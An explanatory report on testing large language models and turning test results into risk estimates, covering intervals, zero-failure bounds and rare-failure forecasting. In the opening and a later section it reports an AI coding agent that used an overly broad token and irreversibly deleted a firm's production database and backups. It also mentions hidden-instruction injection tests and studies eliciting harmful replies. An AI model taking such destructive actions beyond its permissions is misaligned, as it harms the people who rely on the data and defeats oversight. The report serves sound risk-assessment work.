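# Testing large language models for accuracy, robustness and resilience, and what the results say about risk

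## What model risk is and what tests can measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. Organisations build LLMs into software that answers customers, summarises files, writes code and operates other computer systems, and they test that software before and during use. Most tests produce a percentage, such as the share of correct answers. The people who approve the software want to know how much harm it could do in a particular job, and they can't judge that from a percentage alone.

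PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. A good average score would not have revealed the danger, because an agent that made one such deletion in a test of 1,000 coding tasks and did the rest correctly would still score 99.9%.

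### Risk and model risk

Risk combines two quantities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a glossary that NIST (2025) published with a pilot evaluation of AI applications, defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write the same idea as a formula for AI systems:

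$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The first factor is the chance that the system breaks a requirement. The second is the average size of the harm when it does.

An invented example shows why the cost of each error matters. Suppose one assistant gets 980 of 1,000 requests right and each of its 20 errors costs €5 to fix, for a total loss of €100. A second assistant gets 999 right, but its single error costs €50,000. The second is more accurate but loses 500 times as much. Pan and colleagues expect a similar pattern in agents (LLM systems that take actions as well as produce text), with most failures doing no harm and a few being catastrophic. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) accounts for differences in cost between wrong answers by multiplying the probability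 of each response by its cost and adding up the results.

Banks faced this problem with credit and trading models well before LLMs. US bank supervisors issued guidance on it in 2011 and replaced that guidance in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with two other agencies. The letter excludes generative AI, but its vocabulary is still the clearest available. The supervisors define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. For LLMs, the definition must also cover harm to people and actions that software takes without a human decision. In this wider sense, model risk is the potential for harm or loss from decisions and actions based on a model's output.

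The supervisors break model risk into components:

- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself: its complexity, the assumptions behind it, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- **Exposure** is how much the organisation's decisions depend on the output. A bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. For an LLM, a count of the decisions, people or money that depend on the output does the same work.
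- **Purpose** is a matter of judgement about what the model is for. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier than one that doesn't.

Exposure and purpose together make up *materiality*, and overall model risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality. An LLM has much the same inherent risk whether it drafts an internal newsletter or summarises loan files, but the materiality of the two uses is very different.

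The supervisors say that even a model that produces accurate outputs and works as its designers intended can carry high model risk if somebody misapplies it. For example, a tool that summarises loan files well is a poor basis for refusing loans if nobody has tested it for that purpose. Testing the model alone therefore cannot determine its model risk, which also depends on the organisation's exposure and its purpose in using the model. The supervisors also ask banks to assess risk in aggregate, because several models that share data or assumptions can go wrong together. This clearly applies to ten applications built on one LLM.

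### Why LLMs strain ordinary validation

Validation checks whether a model performs as expected for its intended use. The usual techniques assume that inputs fall within a limited range, that the same input always produces the same output, and that there is a correct answer to compare with. A 2026 legal memorandum for US broker-dealers and investment advisers, published on Mondaq, describes how LLMs violate all three assumptions.

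Rewording a request can change a model's answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino gave a small commercial model the rules for classifying a borrower's risk and the details of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Debt payments were 40% of income, which made the borrower a medium risk under the rules. The researchers put the question in five different wordings, 100 times each at three settings of the model's randomness. Although the facts and rules stayed the same, how often the model labelled the borrower high risk depended strongly on the wording. Telling the model to review the ratio before answering did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. A study of one borrower and one model can't establish how common such effects are, but it does show that a test of one wording is weak evidence of how a model will respond to another. People can also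 word a request in more ways than anyone can test.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task give the same result. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, measured 12.5% consistency for a model with 120 billion parameters. High consistency does not guarantee quality. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a study using real credit applications, found that a system could reproduce its decisions perfectly yet have lost the ability to distinguish between applicants.

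Some questions have no single right answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also asked their model for the best music album ever. Asked for one album, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs at the lowest randomness setting. When it could give a ranked list, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* came first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth. Neither answer is an error. Summaries, advice and draft letters are more like this question than the borrower example.

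Even the borrower's case, which has a correct label, was hard to score. Under one wording, some responses opened with "High risk", worked through the arithmetic and then corrected the label to medium. These responses are wrong if the first label counts. If Garcia-Lorite and Merino had counted the final label, they would have scored that wording 100% correct. Which rule is better depends on who or what reads the output. A loan officer would probably read as far as the correction, but a program that picks up only the first line would miss it.

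The last difficulty is that the model under test may change. Most organisations rent their LLM from a vendor, and the Federal Reserve warns that a bank may never receive a vendor model's code, data or methodology. The vendor can also update the model on its own schedule. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that validation can then become out of date because of a change outside the institution's change control. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to carry it across the approval threshold, and an auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal.

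### The model and the application

So far "the model" has meant two different things. The *model* is the trained LLM, and the *application* is everything an organisation builds around it: the instructions it receives, the documents it can search, the software tools it can call, its permissions, and the people who check its output. Han adds orchestration, which determines which components act, in what order and with what information. Changing the orchestration can change a financial decision even if the model stays the same.

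In the PocketOS case, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The cloud provider's interface required no confirmation before deleting a storage volume, and the backups were on the same volume. The newest restore point was months old. The model chose a bad action, but the permissions, the lack of confirmation and the backup arrangements were part of the application, and they allowed that action to cause the loss of the database. A test of the model's coding ability would not have covered them.

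Pan and colleagues describe a similar but less noticeable failure. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the LLM presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No component appears to have failed when each is examined separately. Testers therefore need to name a *use case*, meaning one task that an organisation deploys the model to do, for stated users in a stated setting.

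### Five test targets

The maintenance assistant is a convenient use case for setting out what tests can measure. The tests in this table are invented illustrations.

| Target | Meaning | An example test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of test items on which the system's output is correct under a stated scoring rule | Put 200 questions with answers that engineers have agreed, and count the correct replies |
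| Robustness | How well performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter | Reword the same 200 questions, add typing errors, and compare the two scores |
| Resilience | The ability to keep working, degrade safely or recover after a fault or an attack | Cut off the document search in mid-task, then check that the assistant stops safely and works again once the search returns |
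| Data quality | The correctness, currency and fitness of the data that the system relies on and of the test data | Draw 100 procedures from the library and count those that a newer version has replaced |
| Security | How well the system prevents unauthorised access, use and manipulation | Hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will retrieve, and count how often it acts on it |

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, defines robustness more broadly than the table does. It means maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated. That goal is sensible but hard to test, so the table's narrower definition is more useful for measurement. NIST also treats resilience as part of security, which includes avoiding and repelling attacks as well. One staged attack can therefore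 show both whether the attacker got through and whether the system recovered afterwards.

A good result on one target can hide a bad result on another. If the engineers wrote their 200 model answers from the same out-of-date library that the assistant searches, the assistant can score 100% for accuracy while giving technicians outdated procedures. Only the data quality test would detect this. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so when one improves, the other still needs to be measured.

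### What a reliability claim needs

A test result does not by itself settle what can be claimed about a system. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about an AI system's reliability is valid only if it defines failure, states the range of operating conditions it covers, and is supported by evidence.

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a requirement written down before testing. For Pan and colleagues, failures must include unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as taking an unauthorised action or breaching privacy on the way to a correct answer. They would also count a correct answer that follows unsound reasoning as a failure, but would count it as a success when a system that cannot support a conclusion declines to answer or passes the case to a person. NIST's pilot evaluation treated refusals more strictly. An application violated its guardrail if it released prohibited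 content or withheld permitted content. A meal planner that refused every request would therefore fail, even though it would never suggest a recipe with nuts to somebody with a nut allergy. The two approaches are compatible only if somebody writes down beforehand which requests deserve an answer. Otherwise, a tester could make a cautious system look excellent or useless by deciding afterwards whether its refusals count as successes or failures.

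The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which the claim holds: the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system can access, how much its surroundings may change, and the attacks it should withstand. *Evidence* means test results from before deployment, together with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It applies only to the configuration that produced it. When the prompt, document collection or model version changes, whatever the change affects needs to be tested again. An organisation that rents its model may not know that its evidence no longer applies.

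Self-driving cars offer an example with all three parts. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, from four companies testing in California. The envelope is public roads in that state between December 2017 and November 2019, the failure is a disengagement, and the evidence is mandatory reports and the miles driven, a denominator that AI incident records usually lack. The claim is limited because a disengagement is not a crash, and the count excludes dangerous driving that prompted no takeover. By comparison, a reader told that "our chatbot is 95% accurate" has to guess what counted as an error, for which users, and with which version.

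### From test failure to loss

A test failure becomes a loss when the model also fails in use, that failure has a consequence, and the consequence causes a loss. Each step depends on facts that the previous one doesn't provide.

Estimating a system's failure rate in real use from its test results requires knowing its *operational profile*, the share of each kind of request it receives in use. Suppose that 10% of the questions in the maintenance assistant's test are about hydraulics, and that it gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its failure rate in the test is 5%. If 40% of technicians' questions are about hydraulics, and the assistant's failure rate on each kind of question stays the same, it fails on 20% of real requests.

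Whether a failure in use has consequences depends on the checks applied before the output takes effect. A technician may notice that a procedure is out of date, or a control may block the action. The Mondaq memorandum warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output uncritically, which can reduce human review to a formality. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors therefore needs evidence of how many they catch.

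Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate the expected loss from an AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads. They adapt the formula from bank lending, where expected loss is the probability that a borrower defaults, times the share of the debt lost in a default, times the amount owed. A token with narrower permissions would have reduced the blast radius at PocketOS without making the agent any less likely to err. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection cannot substitute for prevention when review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Their paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and they leave calibration against real deployments as an open problem.

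## Statistical theory: what a limited number of tests says about a failure rate

Calculating expected loss requires a probability of failure, which nobody can observe directly. A tester has to estimate it by running the system on a limited number of cases and counting the failures. How reliable that estimate is for untested cases depends mainly on how many cases the tester ran and how they were chosen.

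### The interval around a failure rate

Suppose the maintenance assistant answers 200 questions and gets 10 wrong. Its observed failure rate is 5%, but another 200 questions of the same kind might have produced 7 errors, or 14. A confidence interval shows how far the observed rate could plausibly be from the true rate because of chance.

Score each question 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let $p$ be the true failure rate. Such a score has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, so the average of $n$ scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The tester doesn't know $p$ and puts the observed rate $\hat p$ in its place:

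$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for LLM tests with many questions. For the assistant, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 2% to 8%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions, because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

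The 95% is a property of the method, meaning that if many testers each drew 200 questions and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The calculation accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn, not for grading errors, which can shift the whole interval in one direction.

The normal approximation is unreliable for small tests. With no failures in 20 questions, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew true accuracies at random, generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions from each, and checked how often the interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

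They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. For no failures in 20 questions it gives 0% to 16%, which is much more believable. For the assistant's 10 errors in 200 it gives 2.7% to 9.0%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, as the best on simulated pass/fail data. Both take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the normal formula on a small test.

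Related questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. If a tester writes five questions about each of 40 procedures, an assistant that misreads one procedure may fail all five questions about it. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the variance for the correlation between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. By that measure, the 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests, even the corrected interval contained the true value too rarely.

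### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A tester who reports 95% accuracy may mean 95% on the 200 questions in the test or 95% on all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes the two. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is expected performance over the wider population of questions that the set is assumed to be drawn from.

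The two have different uncertainties because a score varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, which gives variance between questions. The system may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which gives variance within questions. If a tester draws $n$ questions and puts each one $K$ times, the estimate of generalised accuracy has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

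For benchmark accuracy the first term disappears because the questions are fixed, so enough repeats shrink the uncertainty almost to nothing. Repeats remove only part of the uncertainty in generalised accuracy. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires new questions.

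Miller also warns against turning down the model's randomness to get a steadier score. In one of his examples, doing so removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It also means testing the model with different settings from the ones people will use.

A test can therefore establish that two models differ in benchmark accuracy without establishing that they differ in generalised accuracy. Imagine that models A and B each answer the same 100 questions and always repeat their answers exactly. A gets 85 right and B gets 80. On 10 questions only A is right, on 5 only B is right, and on the other 85 both are right or both are wrong. A's benchmark accuracy is exactly five points higher, with no uncertainty. The estimated difference in generalised accuracy depends on the 15 questions where only one model is right, and a different sample of questions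 could have favoured B. The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to +12.6 points. Because this interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that A would be better on new questions.

That calculation compares the models question by question, as Miller advises. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would have raised the standard error to 5.4 points, because it ignores that both models tend to get the same questions wrong.

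Keller and colleagues tried several estimation methods on 22 LLMs and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The usual method estimates accuracy as the average over all questions, and its standard error as the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. According to NIST's summary of the work, the resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are valid for generalised accuracy, and running each question more times makes them narrower.

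The report's preferred tool narrows them further. A generalised linear mixed model estimates an ability for each LLM and a difficulty for each question at the same time. In its simplest form it is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{LLM } m \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})}{P(\text{it answers wrongly})}=\text{ability}_m-\text{difficulty}_i$$

The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. Since all 22 LLMs answer the same questions, an evaluator can use the fitted model to distinguish a hard question from a weak LLM. The model requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of that distribution. The evaluator can check some of them against the data, but a small organisation testing one application on 200 questions will have much less data for this than NIST had.

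The fitted model also separates variance between runs of the same question from variance between questions. A group of the LLMs averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. If failures fall on the same questions every time, an organisation can try to reduce them by looking for what those questions have in common and sending such questions to a person. If failures are scattered across runs, there may be no such group to find. An organisation needs to run each question more than once to distinguish the two patterns.

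### Reweighting by operational profile

Generalised accuracy refers to questions like those in the test, but the failure rate in use also depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of questions that real users send. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noting that one program can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

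Take a customer service assistant that receives simple questions and disputes. It fails on 1% of simple questions, which make up 80% of traffic, and on 8% of disputes, which make up the other 20%. The failure rate in use is each group's rate weighted by its share of traffic:

$$0.80\times1\% + 0.20\times8\% = 0.8\%+1.6\% = 2.4\%$$

A test set split evenly between the two gives a failure rate of $0.5\times1\%+0.5\times8\%=4.5\%$, nearly twice the real rate. An unweighted score can also be too low, as in the earlier hydraulics example. The weighted sum also shows that disputes produce two-thirds of the failures, although they are a fifth of the traffic.

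An even split is fine as long as the results are reweighted to match real traffic, rather than reporting their plain average as the failure rate in use. With 500 questions of each kind, the reweighted estimate is 2.4%, with a margin of about 0.84 percentage points either way. A random sample of 1,000 requests from real traffic would have a wider margin, about 0.95 points, because it would contain only about 200 disputes, whose failure rate is harder to estimate.

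Reweighting requires the traffic shares, which come from logs or a pilot and can change. If a price rise doubled the share of disputes to 40%, the failure rate would rise to 3.8% with no change in the software. Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each group carries over from test to use, which it won't if the test's disputes are tidier than real ones. Intuition isn't a safe way to form the groups either. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers rated a question and how hard it was for the LLMs.

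### When no test fails

A tester who sees no failures at all can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that one test passes is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% limit, set this equal to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes all 300 tests, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 300 tests. The limit is not an estimate of how often the system fails. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper limit is 1.2%. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the one-sided limit to about 1.6%.

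| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate by another factor of ten requires ten times as many tests, and every reply must be graded. At two minutes a reply, a person would need about 1,000 hours to check 30,000 replies. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the limit doubles.

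Like the intervals above, the bound requires independence and representative sampling. It is no longer valid if a team tests 300 cases, corrects the failures, and reruns the same cases until they all pass, because the system has then been fitted to the test. The team would need a fresh sample to support the 1% claim.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers on safety-critical software applied this arithmetic to extremely low failure rates. Both start from the civil aviation requirement that equipment have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this number is less absurd than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

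Their argument concerns what a perfect test record can show. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, so that the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. An observer who starts with no opinion can treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, high values have become implausible, and the observer's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of survival over that belief gives

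$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is one half. For the same chance of running $10^9$ hours without a failure, the observer would first need to have seen $10^9$ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

The equivalent for separate requests is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, the chance that the next $m$ requests all succeed after $n$ successes. After 300 clean tests, the chance that the next 300 requests all succeed is about 50%. The chance that the next 10,000 all succeed, which is the more relevant figure when deciding whether to launch a busy service, is only 3%.

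In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure. If the probability of failure during a 10-hour mission is $10^{-9}$, the mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

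They also considered whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the improvement after each fix and project it forward. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from six programs. For one program, the curve reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing reveals frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the system less.

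Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If it gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Many LLM applications partly fit this description, since a tool may get a few dozen requests a day while an organisation can run thousands in parallel to test it. But each answer still needs checking, as Butler and Finelli note, and that often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought this had made doubts about the test set-up and the means of judging the answers more important.

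Few LLM applications need a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$, but testing becomes difficult at much higher rates. At one harmful reply per million requests, a service handling a million requests a day would produce about one harmful reply a day. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million tests with no harmful replies.

### What prior evidence can add

The calculation above assumes an observer with no prior opinion, but assessors usually have some relevant knowledge, which may include how similar systems have performed, how the developers worked, or what a simpler earlier version did in use. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results, so strong prior evidence could in principle replace a great deal of testing.

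Littlewood and Strigini considered this reply in 1993 and thought it gained little. In one example, an assessor needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor would essentially have to believe in the million hours before the test began. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify a belief that strong. If a development method has met its target in all of $n$ projects, and the assessor started out with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The same doubt about similarity arises whenever a vendor replaces one LLM with another.

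The Bayesian approach normally requires an assessor to describe prior beliefs in far more detail than the evidence supports. Later work addresses this problem with *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the evidence justifies. The method then searches all prior beliefs that fit what the assessor stated and reports the lowest resulting confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) sets out this worst-case search. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor fills in more of the prior.

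Suppose an assessor has good reason to be 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and can say nothing more. The claim to support is weaker: at most one failure in 1,000. The least favourable belief puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean independent tests, confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^{1000}}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^{1000}+0.1\,(1-0.001)^{1000}}\approx 95.7\%$$

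Under the zero-failure bound, a 95% claim at the same level needs about 3,000 clean tests. The prior evidence therefore reduces the testing needed by perhaps two-thirds, though the comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence are not quite the same. But if the claim were 1 in 10,000, the same as the prior belief, the worst-case confidence would stay at 90% however many tests passed. This is because the remaining 10% of the prior probability could lie just above 1 in 10,000, where a clean record is almost as likely as it is at 1 in 10,000.

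*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when test results may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate. Two imaginary systems show why. One fails once in 1,000 runs on average, independently each time, and has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 runs. The other has a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing, but either all its runs fail or none do, so it has a 99.8% chance of surviving 5,000 runs. A long failure-free record is therefore evidence for the second system, which has the higher chance of failure. For LLMs, this is a reason to distrust thousands of passes on near-copies of one question.

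In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini write that what an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence about it, and they deny having set one numerical limit for all software. They would now put more weight on the probability that a program has no faults, because good development practice is better evidence for that than for a particular low failure rate. This approach seems unlikely to work for an LLM, which answers open-ended requests partly at random. It could work for small pieces of ordinary code around the LLM, such as a check that blocks deletions.

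A more practical reply, also in the 1993 paper, is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need an extremely low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants used separate protection systems to achieve the lower overall failure rate they needed. Requiring confirmation before a deletion follows the same principle, but PocketOS's cloud provider did not require it.

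### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

So far, this section has treated each test as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to that query shows a given bad behaviour. A query that has produced 20 safe replies may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk when the model is in use, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

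They first convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and stretches out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for a broad class of distributions the upper tail becomes a straight line when plotted suitably. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, then for high scores

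$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The share of queries scoring above the worst of $n$ should be roughly $1/n$, so the forecast for its score is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, where $a$ is negative. They then convert the score back into a probability.

To illustrate the line with made-up figures, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$) and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have found no failures.

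The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. An LLM wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training). They compared their method, which fits a line to the tail of the data, with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the data.

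The forecasts were more accurate than those from the simpler log-normal curve, but still rough. They missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal curve. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. More encouragingly, the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

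Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were also larger and so easier to estimate.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A billion real queries would be a million times larger than a test of 1,000. They expect the line to extend that far but have no data at that scale. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which ten queries happened to be in the test.

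Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, improve the input to such forecasts. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

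Their results on five small open models show how much a single reply per query can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The probability of a harmful reply also depended heavily on wording. It was about 1 in a million for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 and about 1 in 5 for a paraphrase of the same request. A test population that leaves out ordinary rewordings therefore won't support a forecast about real users.

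Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen queries, and their predictions were close. However, this was a fairly easy test of extrapolation. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test. With 25 paraphrases of each request, a random split would also put some version of nearly every request in both the test and the deployment. Neither study compares a forecast with records from a live system.

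The sampling method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights, which an organisation that rents its LLM doesn't have. It can still estimate each query's probability of failure by sending the query repeatedly, as Jones and colleagues did with 100 to 500 replies per query. Most queries with a probability far below 1 in 500 will then show no failures, and for each of those the tester has only the $3/n$ bound.

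## Fixed question sets: measuring accuracy

All of these calculations start from a count of failures, so a person or a program must first decide which replies failed. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. In an automated benchmark, software submits the questions and applies the rule. Changing the rule can shift a result much more than sampling error does, and can reverse which of two models looks better.

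### From item to score

NIST has drafted voluntary practices for this kind of test, numbered AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST page that introduced the draft in January 2026, divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and selecting a benchmark, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and a July guide to automated evaluations by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still referred to the draft.

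Suppose an engineer's objective is to find out what share of technicians' questions about pumps the maintenance assistant answers correctly. No public benchmark covers her company's pumps, so she writes her own items, each with a question ("What torque do the cover bolts need?") and a reference answer ("45 N·m").

A program puts each question into a template with instructions such as "give a number and a unit". It sends the resulting prompt to the assistant, records the version and settings used, and stores the reply: "Tighten the bolts to 45 newton metres, in a cross pattern." Code then extracts the answer, "45 newton metres", and compares it with the reference. If the reference is written differently, this correct reply scores 0 when the comparison requires identical text, but 1 when the code first converts both answers to the same units. The average score over all items is the accuracy,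 which the engineer should report with its interval, the settings and the scoring rule.

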